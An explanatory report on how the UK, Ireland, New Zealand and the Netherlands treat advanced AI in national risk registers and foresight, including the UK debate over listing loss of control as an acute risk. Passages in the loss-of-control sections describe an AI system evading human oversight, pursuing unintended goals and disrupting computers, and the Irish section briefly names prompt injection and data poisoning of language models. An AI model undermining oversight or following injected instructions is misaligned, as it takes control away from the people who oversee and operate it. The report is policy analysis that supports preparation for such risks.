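# How governments put advanced AI into national risk registers and strategic foresight

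## What national risk registers and foresight units do

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious risks to the country, usually drawn from a fuller classified assessment. Each entry describes one kind of emergency, such as a pandemic or a long power cut, with estimates of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The register is mainly for people who plan for emergencies. Some governments also have a strategic foresight unit, which studies several possible futures in a structured way to test present decisions, without predicting which will happen. Its work is for ministers and officials who have to commit to a policy before they know the conditions it will face. Governments have recently started to cover advanced AI in both registers and foresight work, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors.

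The United Kingdom's register goes back to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which defines an emergency and sets out what local responders must do to prepare for one. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment*, the Act requires emergency responders in England and Wales to cooperate in maintaining a public register of the risks in their area. The national assessment stayed confidential for a few more years. The UK Government's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) dates the first public edition to August 2008. That edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2008), concedes that much of what goes into risk registers is unsurprising. It adds that emergency planners had still found them useful, because comparing very different risks on a roughly like-for-like basis helps in deciding which ones to plan for.

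### A river flood on its way through the register

River flooding is a convenient risk to follow because it is so familiar in the UK. According to the UK Government, severe rain in June and July 2007 flooded about 48,000 households and 7,300 businesses across England.

A risk enters the process when experts put it forward. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, writes in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that it consults people from the UK and devolved governments, scientists, independent experts and practitioners. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the aim is to identify risks that each have a substantial impact at national level and together represent the whole risk landscape well enough to plan from, without listing everything that could go wrong.

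Each risk has a lead government department, which is responsible for ensuring that planning, response and recovery arrangements exist. The Cabinet Office designates it, usually choosing the department that already runs policy in the area. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs leads on floods in England until the recovery phase, which the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) assigns to what was then the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland manage their own floods. The National Audit Office explains in *Government resilience* (2023) that responsibility changes hands because the impacts and the skills needed change from one phase to the next. A single department may also not be enough for a "whole-system" risk, which would hit many sectors at once.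 Since the Covid-19 Inquiry, the Cabinet Office has co-led the planning for each of these risks, although the UK Government decided to keep the lead-department model.

The lead department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded, as the basis for planning. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, an entry in the 2023 edition, describes two weeks of rain that end in a flood at night in a large urban area. Other regions may flood too, and melting snow may add to the water. Rivers rise over the defences and may break through them. Some people die and many others have to leave their homes, a significant proportion of them with help. Electricity and telecoms fail for days or weeks. Officials add a milder variation with fewer breaches and a harsher one in which surface water floods ground that is already saturated.

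The public entry leaves out most of the numbers, giving only "a substantial number" for the homes and businesses that lose power. The analysis behind it is more exact, and few if any national risks have better evidence. *Planning for the risk of widespread flooding* describes how the Environment Agency generated candidate worst cases for the 2016 assessment and then selected from among them. It used historical data on river flow and rainfall, with a statistical model of how likely extremes are to strike several places together.

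Officials stress that the scenario is not a forecast of what is most likely to happen, but even a sensible one can mislead. Before 2023 the pandemic scenario described an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for flu would largely work for other diseases that spread by the respiratory route. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* records that officials replaced it with a more generic scenario after Covid-19, which was a different disease from the one they had described. The Cabinet Office now reports an approach that covers all five routes of transmission.

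The department then scores the flood scenario for likelihood and impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The likelihood score reflects the estimated chance that the event happens at least once in the next five years. The department uses a two-year window for terrorism, cyber attacks and other malicious acts because those threats change faster. To score impact, it rates the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combines the ratings into a single figure.

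Panels of technical and scientific experts then review the submission. Each panel has an independent chair, and the members come from industry, charities and universities as well as government. The UK Government says their job includes marking where the evidence is uncertain and helping to resolve inconsistent impact scores. Its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) presents this range of members as a guard against groupthink.

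The scores place the flood on the likelihood-impact matrix, a grid that positions each risk by banded scores for its chance of happening and its harm. River flooding scores 4 out of 5 for impact ("significant") and has a likelihood of between 1% and 5%. In the 2026 edition it shares that box with heatwaves, a failure of the gas supply and a nuclear miscalculation between countries that are not British allies. The grid is meant for comparing such different risks, because a planner who has to divide one budget between floods and gas supplies needs a common scale, even a rough one.

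Planners use the national assessment. For river floods, the Environment Agency leads on preparation and response, the Flood Forecasting Centre aims to give at least three days' notice, and more than 100 specialist rescue teams are ready to deploy across the country. Local resilience forums turn the assessment into registers for their own areas. England has 38 of these partnerships, which bring the emergency services together with other public, private and voluntary bodies.

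Much of this preparation would also help in emergencies other than floods. A care home without electricity needs much the same help whether a flood or a cyberattack cut off the supply. The government therefore uses common-consequence planning, which means preparing for effects that many risks share, such as loss of power or communications. This also helps it prepare for risks missing from its list, since officials accept that no assessment will identify every possible risk.

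### Secret and public, sudden and slow

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that government departments and local resilience forums work from. Earlier editions of the register followed the NSRA more loosely. The Cabinet Office explains that the 2023 edition was the first to adopt the NSRA's structure, content and method, as part of a policy of being "transparent by default". The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

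The government groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots only the average score for each group, and it leaves a few highly sensitive subjects out of the public register altogether. A risk missing from the public register may still have a full entry in the classified one, so the absence of AI from the public version would not show that nobody had assessed it.

The register also deliberately leaves out chronic risks, which are long-running challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life and can make acute risks worse. Acute risks are discrete, time-bound events that require an emergency response. A river flood is an acute risk, and the climate change that makes such floods more frequent is a chronic one. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The UK Government removed them partly because people who use the register mostly want to know what emergencies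 to prepare for, and partly because it found that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, enduring risks. A planner can use an estimate of the chance of a flood within five years, but climate change is already happening, so estimating the probability that it will "occur" would not help.

The UK Government now covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which groups 26 of them under seven themes. Because chronic and acute risks overlap, the government requires the owner of each risk to show, at every update of the NSRA and the register, how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to acute events and make them worse.

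### What a foresight unit produces

A department has to choose one flood scenario before it can score the risk, while a foresight unit considers several possible futures without choosing between them.

Singapore took up scenario planning early. Peter Ho, who later headed the civil service, recounts in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future* that in the 1980s, as a deputy secretary in the Ministry of Defence, he wrote a paper suggesting that government could use scenario planning the way the oil company Royal Dutch Shell did. The ministry experimented with the method in the late 1980s. According to the Centre's *Who We Are*, the government set up a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office in 1995 and added the Centre, a think tank for open-ended work on the long term, in 2009. The first set of national scenarios dates from 1997, and the Centre's *Foresight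 2017* (2017) counts five more sets in the next twenty years.

The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Our Approach* describes several foresight products, roughly in the order they are used. Horizon scanning comes early and is a systematic search for the first signs of changes that could matter later. The Centre does this partly by asking leading thinkers in various sectors which issues they see emerging. Analysts then try to interpret the findings, for example by working out which trigger events could change the course of an existing trend. Next they write scenarios, a handful of plausible stories about the future meant to challenge the assumptions behind current strategy. They may also use backcasting, which starts from a future that people want or fear and works backwards to the policies that would lead there. Officials try out strategies in fictional situations during workshops and war games.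 Finally, staff monitor indicators for signs that one of the imagined futures has begun to arrive.

A foresight unit studying river flooding might write three or four accounts of the country in 2050 rather than estimate the probability of a two-week downpour. In one, for example, insurers have stopped covering property on the flood plains, and in another, half the population has moved towards the coast. The unit might then meet with housing and transport officials to work out which of today's building plans still make sense in every scenario.

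Foresight units prefer stories to estimates partly because they have been wrong before. In *Foresight 2014*, the Centre for Strategic Futures looked back on an earlier assessment of energy security that shale gas had made outdated within a few years. It concluded that such disruptions are almost impossible to predict, and that the real lesson was to prepare for possible futures rather than to try to make better near-term assessments.

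Scenarios give a finance ministry nothing to rank, and because they don't predict which future will happen, events can hardly prove them wrong. A risk score at least commits someone to a number that a panel can challenge. According to Ho, Singapore has responded to the first problem by building scenarios into its annual planning and budget cycle, so that officials consider them when they are already making decisions.

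The two approaches overlap in practice. British lead departments must scan the horizon for new risks in their own areas, and when officials needed a way to assess chronic risks, they used futures methods similar to Singapore's.

### Why AI fits awkwardly

AI belongs in several of these places at once. It is already in use, and its gradual effects on jobs, the economy and social trust look like a chronic risk. Attackers can also use it. The UK Government observes that AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry, which worsens acute risks already in the register and does not obviously call for a new entry. AI could also cause unprecedented national emergencies, above all through loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. The Environment Agency could build its worst-case flood scenario from records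 of rain and river levels, but no department has comparable records for an emergency of that kind. Asked in a parliamentary question about the possibility of including loss-of-control scenarios in the next register, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

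## Where the United Kingdom lists AI among its national risks

A government can account for AI risks in four ways. It can list AI as an acute risk, with a scenario, a score and a lead department, as the UK does for river flooding. It can class AI as a chronic risk and describe its gradual effects in a separate document. It can give AI no entry but treat it as an aggravating factor that changes how officials assess cyber attacks, fraud and other listed risks. Or one department can keep a register of AI risks outside the national assessment.

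How the United Kingdom lists AI affects who has to do what. An acute entry makes one department responsible for preparing for an emergency. A chronic entry mostly informs policy and doesn't require anyone to write an emergency plan. Treating AI as an aggravating factor spreads the work among the departments responsible for other risks, each of which considers only its own. A separate register can go into more detail, but it is not part of the assessment that local emergency planners use.

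Between August 2023 and July 2026, the UK listed AI as a chronic risk, as an aggravating factor, and in a separate departmental register. Based on public evidence, it has not listed AI as an acute risk.

### August 2023: AI among the chronic risks

In the opening paragraph of the 2023 edition's *Foreword*, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote that technologies such as AI "are transforming our world – bringing with them opportunities, but also a number of risks". In the pages on chronic risks, the UK Government calls AI "another risk being examined by the government". It adds that advances in AI have "a number of implications spanning chronic and acute risks", which already leans towards treating AI as an aggravating factor. However, both of its examples are slow harms, namely an increase in misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country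 handles AI badly.

A box on AI follows similar boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. Officials could put figures on those risks, estimating that antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and that organised crime costs the country at least £37 billion. For AI they could cite only "a range of potential risks" and "uncertainty about its transformative impact". Most of the box is about policy, including the National AI Strategy of 2021, a taskforce on foundation models, and the government's promises to host the first global summit on AI safety and to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks.

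The government kept both promises that autumn. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the Central AI Risk Function to coordinate work on reducing AI risks, including loss of control. It works with the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The government launched the institute at the summit as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. At the same summit, in November 2023, the UK signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a more specific concern than any in the register's box on AI.

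Timing probably explains some of the difference. Officials took the 89 acute risks in the 2023 edition from a national assessment they had finalised in autumn 2022, at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers announced the summit and the central risk function in 2023, after the list was settled.

### January 2025: AI stays where it was

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2025* on 16 January 2025. It was the first public edition to draw on a new process that allowed officials to reassess individual risks as the evidence changed, without waiting for the next full assessment.

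The more flexible process did not produce an acute entry for AI. The UK Government again published 89 risks, and none of their titles mentions AI. None of the eleven changes it lists since August 2023 is about AI either, though they include new scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and transport. Pat McFadden, the minister who wrote the new foreword, did not mention AI in it, but he did mention the floods in Valencia, wildfires in the United States and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world.

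According to Jarvis, AI remained a chronic risk in this edition, and the main change was in how the government handled such risks. In 2023 the government was still setting up a separate process for them. In January 2025 it reported that the process was in place, but it did not publish the results for another six months.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025

The UK Government published those results on 8 July 2025 as the *Chronic risks analysis*. AI is one of five risks under the theme of technology and cyber security. The others are cyber threats, end-to-end encryption, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. Only 25 of the 26 risks have a published assessment, because officials were still reviewing the one on encryption.

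The Cabinet Office designed the method with the Government Office for Science. They did not use the usual scoring, which the UK Government considers less effective for chronic risks. That choice makes sense for AI's effect on jobs or public debate, but it is less convincing for sudden events that AI might cause, and the analysis has no other method for those.

Instead of scoring each risk, the team gathered published evidence and asked experts in government and universities to challenge it. The team then described how the risk might develop. It used existing government scenarios where it could and held workshops to generate ideas where there were none. Finally, it mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

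The government suggests that organisations use the results in workshops. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. The group then follows the most challenging scenario from the first year out to 20 years and beyond. In the government's example, which combines AI with cyber threats and skills shortages, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, and many firms try to hire more people to defend their systems but cannot find any. The group then works out what it would change, continue or close down, and chooses three priorities. The exercise can expose unnoticed weaknesses, but it does not show whether one risk, such as AI, is a bigger problem than another, such as antimicrobial resistance.

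The AI entry is four pages long and deals mainly with frontier AI, which the government defines as highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It opens with the statement that the computing power used to train AI models "is currently doubling every 3-4 months". That figure comes from a 2023 review, so it was about two years old when the entry was published.

Most of the harms in the entry were already visible in 2025. Models trained on biased data can produce unfair decisions, and attackers can insert harmful data into a training set to distort the results. Training on personal data raises concerns about privacy and copyright. Criminals can use generative AI to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material. AI can also produce convincing disinformation and help new attackers get into cyber crime.

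The government is less sure about employment. It thinks businesses could combine people with frontier AI more often than they replace people with it. It also warns that automating cognitive tasks could disrupt a range of industries and reduce income tax receipts, because fewer people would be in work. It adds that wider use of AI could increase energy consumption and worsen global inequality.

According to the entry, biased systems could be particularly harmful for groups that are already disadvantaged, and workers with repetitive tasks, for instance in finance and insurance, are especially exposed to automation. The mitigations it lists are the AI Security Institute, an AI laboratory in the National Health Service and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024 to bring universities, industry and the intelligence agencies together. The government notes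 that the mitigations throughout the analysis are examples and may not represent current policy. The entry also lists benefits of AI, including better diagnosis, new drugs and higher productivity.

In the near term, the government expects that AI-enabled disinformation could reduce trust in government, the media and technology companies, especially among people affected by job losses. Easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. Further ahead, it is uncertain how many jobs AI will displace and how many it will create. The government also sees a possible arms race between countries, which would make it harder for them to agree on how to manage misuse.

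A diagram at the end connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, such as organised crime and fraud. The two acute ones are cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with a note that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". Here the government treats AI as a chronic risk that can also make other risks worse. Several risks in the analysis have more connections than AI. State threats have the most direct connections, followed by terrorism, cyber security and climate change.

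The AI entry does not mention loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. The closest passage is a remark in the definition that AI may advance faster than safety measures. In every future the entry describes, people misuse AI, compete over it or lose work to it. The gap is odd because the government had already commissioned a report on how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies. RAND, a US-based research organisation, published it later the same month.

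### July 2026: AI inside other risks

The UK Government published a short guide for new readers with the 2026 edition. In it, the government gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. It also says it will keep monitoring "how current and emerging AI capabilities impact the risks in the NRR", such as cyber attacks.

Risk owners must show how chronic risks affect acute events, so this monitoring becomes work for particular departments. For example, a department that owns the risk of a cyber attack on hospitals might have to ask whether AI now allows less skilled attackers to attempt one, which could raise the likelihood. It might also ask whether hospitals that depend on AI would cope worse with losing their computers, which could raise the impact.

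This is probably the most useful thing the UK has done with AI in its risk assessment so far, because it reaches departments that would otherwise have no reason to think about AI. Its weakness is that every risk owner starts from an event already on the list and asks how AI affects it, so no owner has to consider emergencies that AI could cause but that are not on the list.

Several of the entries added in 2026 have some connection with AI. Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that "AI offers new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks against us", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The table combines the magazine's descriptions of the new entries with those in the official guide.

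| New entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers break into one or more data centres where companies rent space for their servers, and steal data. Disaster recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years. |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | A national disruption that the government groups with accidents and system failures. |
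| Digital resilience failure | An outage like that of July 2024 shuts down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting. |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Destructive malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its own systems. A large population loses water and wastewater services, and recovery takes months. |
| Cyber attack on policing | Police lose access to intelligence and operational information, which puts investigations, prosecutions and staff at risk. The worst effects last days and the disruption could last months. |
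| Interference in democratic processes | Attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material and a worsening online information space, with or without foreign involvement. |

All of these risks could occur without AI. The government discusses the two data infrastructure entries and the digital resilience entry under the heading "technology and AI", but it argues there that people have come to rely on vulnerable systems. AI is more clearly relevant to the deliberate attacks, which it can make cheaper and faster, and to election interference, where the government had already warned in 2025 about convincing AI-made disinformation.

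None of the new risks is a loss-of-control scenario. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government counts seven, and the guide's account of what changed also lists seven: two on data infrastructure and one each on digital resilience, water, democratic interference, the criminal justice system and the gas transmission network. Infosecurity Magazine also lists the cyber attack on policing, which would make eight unless officials count it under criminal justice. The guide's list of the most significant risks does not include loss of control either, though the classified assessment could.

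### The argument over loss of control

Nine months before the 2026 edition, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, raised loss of control of AI as a matter of national security. In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, quoted by the House of Lords Library, he said MI5 needed to examine possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the danger of hype and scaremongering, and that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". He added that AI might never mean any harm, but that "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". McCallum did not estimate how likely this was, so his remarks are evidence of little more than that MI5 thinks the risk worth studying.

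In February 2026, Jarvis answered the question about loss of control and the next register by saying that the government keeps all risks under review, without giving a yes or no. He pointed to the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which "covers the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK" and includes loss-of-control scenarios. The Chronic Risks Analysis entry leaves out loss of control, so only the departmental register is relevant to the question. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios or say who would lead the response if one of them happened.

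Ministers accept that the risk of losing control of AI deserves attention. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in December 2025 that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". In March 2026 he wrote that the government was preparing for emerging risks from AI, including "the possibility of very rapid progress". Asked the same day whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, he cited the AI Security Institute's work to make the evaluation of AI risks more rigorous. Whether loss of control should also have an acute entry in the national register remains in dispute.

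The case for an entry is mostly practical. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and began to disrupt other computers, that would meet the government's definition of an acute risk. An entry would require one department to take responsibility for the risk, write a reasonable worst-case scenario and defend it before outside experts. Emergency planners outside that department could then use the scenario in their own planning. The departmental AI register may already lead to some of this, but Jarvis's answer does not show that it does.

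The lack of a past case to build a scenario from need not stop officials from assessing a risk from AI. The UK Government already gives a likelihood and an impact score to "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, and counts a pandemic of this kind among the country's most significant risks. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because pandemics have happened before, and officials can use Covid-19 and earlier outbreaks to estimate how many people would fall ill.

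A more serious difficulty is that people mean different things by loss of control. The House of Lords Library distinguishes between passive and active loss of control, following the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK and other governments commissioned. Passive loss of control happens when people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or opaque to check, or because competition pushes organisations to automate too much. Active loss of control happens when an AI system undermines human oversight, either because someone designed it to or because it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Passive loss of control would usually be gradual, so it is a chronic risk that the government could add to the existing AI entry, whereas active loss of control is the kind that could become an emergency. The first recommendation in RAND's report for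 the government was that governments and developers agree on a clear definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, which suggests that they had neither in mid-2025.

In December 2025, when the Library was preparing its briefing, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. The AI Security Institute had just reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to undermine control were improving. A judgement about what current systems can do may soon be out of date, so it is a poor reason to leave an entry out of a document that people will plan from for a year or more.

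Opponents of an acute entry can also point to the government's other tools, but most of these are for prevention, while the national register is for preparing for emergencies that prevention has failed to stop. One team at the AI Security Institute designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people check behaviour that an automated monitor has marked as suspicious. Another funds research into making AI systems follow human intentions. The Central AI Risk Function coordinates work across AI risks, and the departmental register records them.

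Common-consequence planning fills part of that gap, since it would help with a power cut caused by an AI system. But someone would also have to stop the system, and a plan for a long power cut is unlikely to cover that. RAND recommended that developers set up procedures for escalating and containing incidents. It also recommended that governments create channels for companies to disclose incidents, and consider making reporting compulsory. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has proposed that countries agree on off switches for AI systems that have evaded human control. It would need to be clear before an emergency began who in government was responsible for these arrangements.

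The strongest argument against an acute entry is that there is no agreed scenario, but that is a better reason to keep the entry narrow than to omit it. Officials could limit the entry to active loss of control and state how uncertain the likelihood is. They could start with the loss-of-control scenarios that, according to Jarvis, the science department already has in its own register.

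## How other governments list AI in their national risk assessments

The UK's dispute over listing AI as an acute risk depends on its distinction between emergencies and slow-building problems. Other governments draw that line differently or not at all, so they categorize AI in different ways. Ireland names AI in the title of one of its national risks. New Zealand includes it in a wider risk about emerging technologies. The Netherlands has no separate theme for AI in its main risk analysis, and its analysts mostly study how AI changes other threats. In the United States, officials carrying out a law on global catastrophes asked for an assessment of AI alongside nuclear war and supervolcanoes.

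### Ireland: a risk with its own title

Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment, which the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* compares. One is an overview of strategic risks that the Department of the Taoiseach, which serves the prime minister, has produced almost every year since 2014. The other is produced every three years by a task force under the Minister for Defence, and departments use it to plan for emergencies that may need national coordination. The task force's assessment is the closer equivalent of the UK's register, but AI has its entry in the strategic overview.

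The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" as one of 24 strategic risks. The entry appears under technological risks, along with energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The corresponding entry a year earlier was "Disruptive technology", according to the Government of Ireland's *The National Risk Assessment 2024 Public Consultation* (2024).

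Officials were already writing about AI under the old title. The 2023 edition warned that AI posed a significant threat to Irish jobs, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI poses significant threat to Irish jobs, says report*. It also warned that AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and conspiracy theories could distort markets, undermine social cohesion or cause political instability. Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023) noted that Leo Varadkar, then Taoiseach, mentioned AI in his introduction. The new title in 2024 therefore looks more like a change of emphasis than the discovery of a new risk. None of the 24 titles refers to loss of control, and the harms the press picked out in 2023 come from people misusing AI or employers adopting it.

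A risk can get onto this list fairly easily. A steering group with members from every department draws up a draft list, a literature review supports the analysis of the risks on it, and the public then comments, which in 2024 it could do from 22 April to 17 May. The OECD likens the result to the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, an annual survey of worldwide dangers. The list is meant to get politicians and the public discussing risks over the short, medium and long term, so AI can be included without a worst-case scenario. Including it also commits nobody to much. The present Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, has said that the assessment is "not intended to replicate or displace" the detailed preparations that departments and agencies make.

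Those preparations draw on the emergency assessment, the one whose scoring the OECD describes. After training, groups of experts place familiar risks on a grid of impact and probability. The top four risks in the latest edition, published in March 2024, are a pandemic, a cyber attack, an infection resistant to antimicrobial drugs and disruption to critical supply chains.

For newer risks, the expert groups instead consider how confident they are about the risk and what would have to happen for it to emerge. Departments are meant to look for early signs and then recommend whether to move the risk into the full assessment, keep watching it or drop it. A public servant told the OECD that this practice had not become established across departments and agencies.

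The OECD rates Ireland highly for spotting emerging risks but finds two gaps in how it assesses them. Each expert group looks for new risks within its own specialism, so a risk that spans several fields may not be covered by any group. Irish officials also define an emerging risk as one "not yet ready for full risk assessment" but likely to arrive in the medium to long term. The OECD objects that this treats "emerging" as if it meant "delayed", and that a risk may arrive while officials are still waiting to assess it. Both criticisms are general, but they apply well to AI. An AI failure could start in a bank or a hospital and spread through a shared supplier before officials agree that AI is ready for a full risk assessment.

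Ireland also treats AI as a driver of cyber risk. Its National Cyber Security Centre published a second national cyber risk assessment in December 2025, which Mondaq's *Cyber Threats Facing Ireland's Critical Services, Systems And Infrastructure* summarises. The Centre is partly concerned about the AI systems themselves. Operators of critical infrastructure are connecting large language models to their systems, and attackers can manipulate those models by hiding instructions in material the models process (prompt injection) or by tampering with their training data (data poisoning). These threats are more specific than the title of the strategic risk, and operators can check for them.

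The 2024 edition of the strategic list is still the latest. The government published none in 2025, the first gap since 2014 apart from the pandemic disruption, according to The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026). In reply to a parliamentary question, Martin said that the 2024 edition "remains valid today" and that his department hoped to produce the next one later in 2026. It had not appeared by 12 October, according to the newspaper's *No national risk assessment published for more than two years* (2026).

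### New Zealand: one technology among several

New Zealand's register has 28 national risks. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet defines them as hazards and threats that could have serious immediate or long-term effects and may need action at national level. That definition covers both sudden and slow risks, so the register lists drought and organised crime alongside earthquakes and tsunamis. The government could therefore add AI without first deciding whether it is an emergency.

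AI entered as part of a risk titled "Technological disruption due to adoption or misuse of emerging, critical and sensitive technologies". DPMC counts AI, autonomous systems, biotechnologies and quantum technologies among these. It names automated cyber attacks and disinformation as the harms from AI. For the other technologies, it mentions malicious uses of biotechnology, quantum computers that break current encryption, and the interception or manipulation of data on next-generation communication networks.

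The title covers both adoption and misuse, but all of these examples are misuse. The failure of an AI system that a hospital relied on would fit the title, but the description would not help an official plan for it. The description would not help with loss of control either. An official could argue that loss of control falls under "technological disruption", but the description does not mention it.

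Grouping the technologies also makes the risk hard to score. A single likelihood would have to cover both AI-made disinformation, which is already common, and quantum codebreaking, which is not. The public table gives no likelihood or impact for this risk or any other, so it is unclear how officials deal with the problem.

Ownership is clearer, because each risk has a strategic coordination agency that leads the approach to it across government. For emerging technologies this is DPMC itself. A department at the centre of government is a sensible owner for a risk that touches most other departments, but DPMC is busy. It also coordinates work on terrorism and foreign interference and shares responsibility for major cyber incidents. The table's column for further information directs readers to a national response plan for space weather and to the National Cyber Security Centre for cyber incidents.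 The column is empty for emerging technologies, but it is also empty for armed conflict, for which the government presumably does have plans, so a blank shows only that there is nothing for the public to read.

The 2025 version of the register is also an annex to DPMC's *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards*, a briefing for parliament on hazards such as earthquakes and floods. In it, officials discuss "harnessing technology and AI" as one way to make the country more resilient. A government can reasonably see AI as both a hazard and a tool, but emergency services that come to depend on AI have one more system that can fail during a disaster.

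### The Netherlands: AI as an amplifier

Dutch officials use a more elaborate method than Ireland's strategic list or New Zealand's public table. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) commissions the national risk analysis from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research institutes and intelligence services. The *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) contains more than sixty scenarios under nine themes. Experts scored each scenario's likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and its impact from "limited" to "catastrophic", both on five-point scales. They judged impact by the damage to six national interests, including physical safety, economic security, and social and political stability.

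AI is not one of the nine themes; the closest is cyber threats. The analysts ranked an attack on a cloud service provider among the nine scenarios with the highest combined likelihood and impact, and added that the knock-on effects of cyber threats are sometimes difficult to estimate. Timing may again partly explain AI's absence, since the expert sessions took place in January and February 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

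The scenarios can still be useful for events that nobody specifically predicted. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine after the sessions had ended, but the analysts had already included a scenario in which an EU member state is temporarily occupied. The cloud attack scenario might also be useful for an attack that relies on AI, at least for assessing the consequences.

The update two years later, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), gives AI more attention. It reviews developments under each of the existing threat themes and then has separate chapters on technologies, the first of which is on AI. AI also appears in the chapter on infectious disease. According to that chapter, AI could speed up the analysis of DNA from possible pathogens and help monitor waste water. It could also make it easier for malicious people to get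 information about harmful agents and how to produce them, although they would still need money, facilities and materials. The analysts conclude that technology could raise or lower the risk, and that the overall picture has not changed significantly since 2022.

The analysts are much more definite about climate change. They expect extreme weather, floods and wildfires to become more likely and more damaging. For example, a hurricane of the strongest category now hits the northern islands of the Dutch Caribbean about once every 39 years, and they expect one every 20 to 34 years in the period to 2050. Climate change and AI both affect other risks in this analysis, but only climate change comes with estimates that an official could use to revise a score. For disease, the analysts had a plausible way for AI to raise the risk and a plausible way for it to lower the risk, but they could not estimate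 the net effect.

In December 2024, AIVD, MIVD and NCTV's *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024) addressed AI more directly. The AIVD and MIVD are the civilian and military intelligence services. The report examined AI's effects on the same national interests that the risk analysis uses. Under territorial security, it covered AI in warfare and hackers' use of language models. Under economic security, it considered Dutch dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI. It concluded that AI very probably strengthens existing threats to national security, according to Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*.

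Dependence on suppliers is an unusual item because a country can lose access to AI through a trade dispute or a supplier's decision, without any fault in the technology. The Dutch analysts were already considering this kind of risk in trade in 2022, when two of their top nine scenarios concerned dependence on foreign production and on imported fossil fuels.

None of this work replaced the 2022 analysis. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government listed technological developments as one of four areas in which the network had seen a transition since 2022, along with geopolitics, climate policy and the economy. Its *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) then confirmed that the 2022 analysis and the security strategy that followed from it remain the framework for the whole of government. Dutch officials thus have material on AI from 2024, but the scenario scores still rest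 on expert judgments from early 2022.

| | Ireland | New Zealand | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | Strategic list, 2024 | National Risk Register, 2025 | Risk analysis of 2022, with a trend analysis in 2024 |
| Place of AI | In the title of one of 24 risks | Part of one of 28 risks, on emerging technologies | None of nine themes; a chapter of its own in the trend analysis |
| Harms named | Job losses, disinformation, deepfakes, political instability (2023 edition) | Automated cyber attacks, disinformation | Use in war and by hackers, easier access to information on harmful agents, dependence on suppliers |
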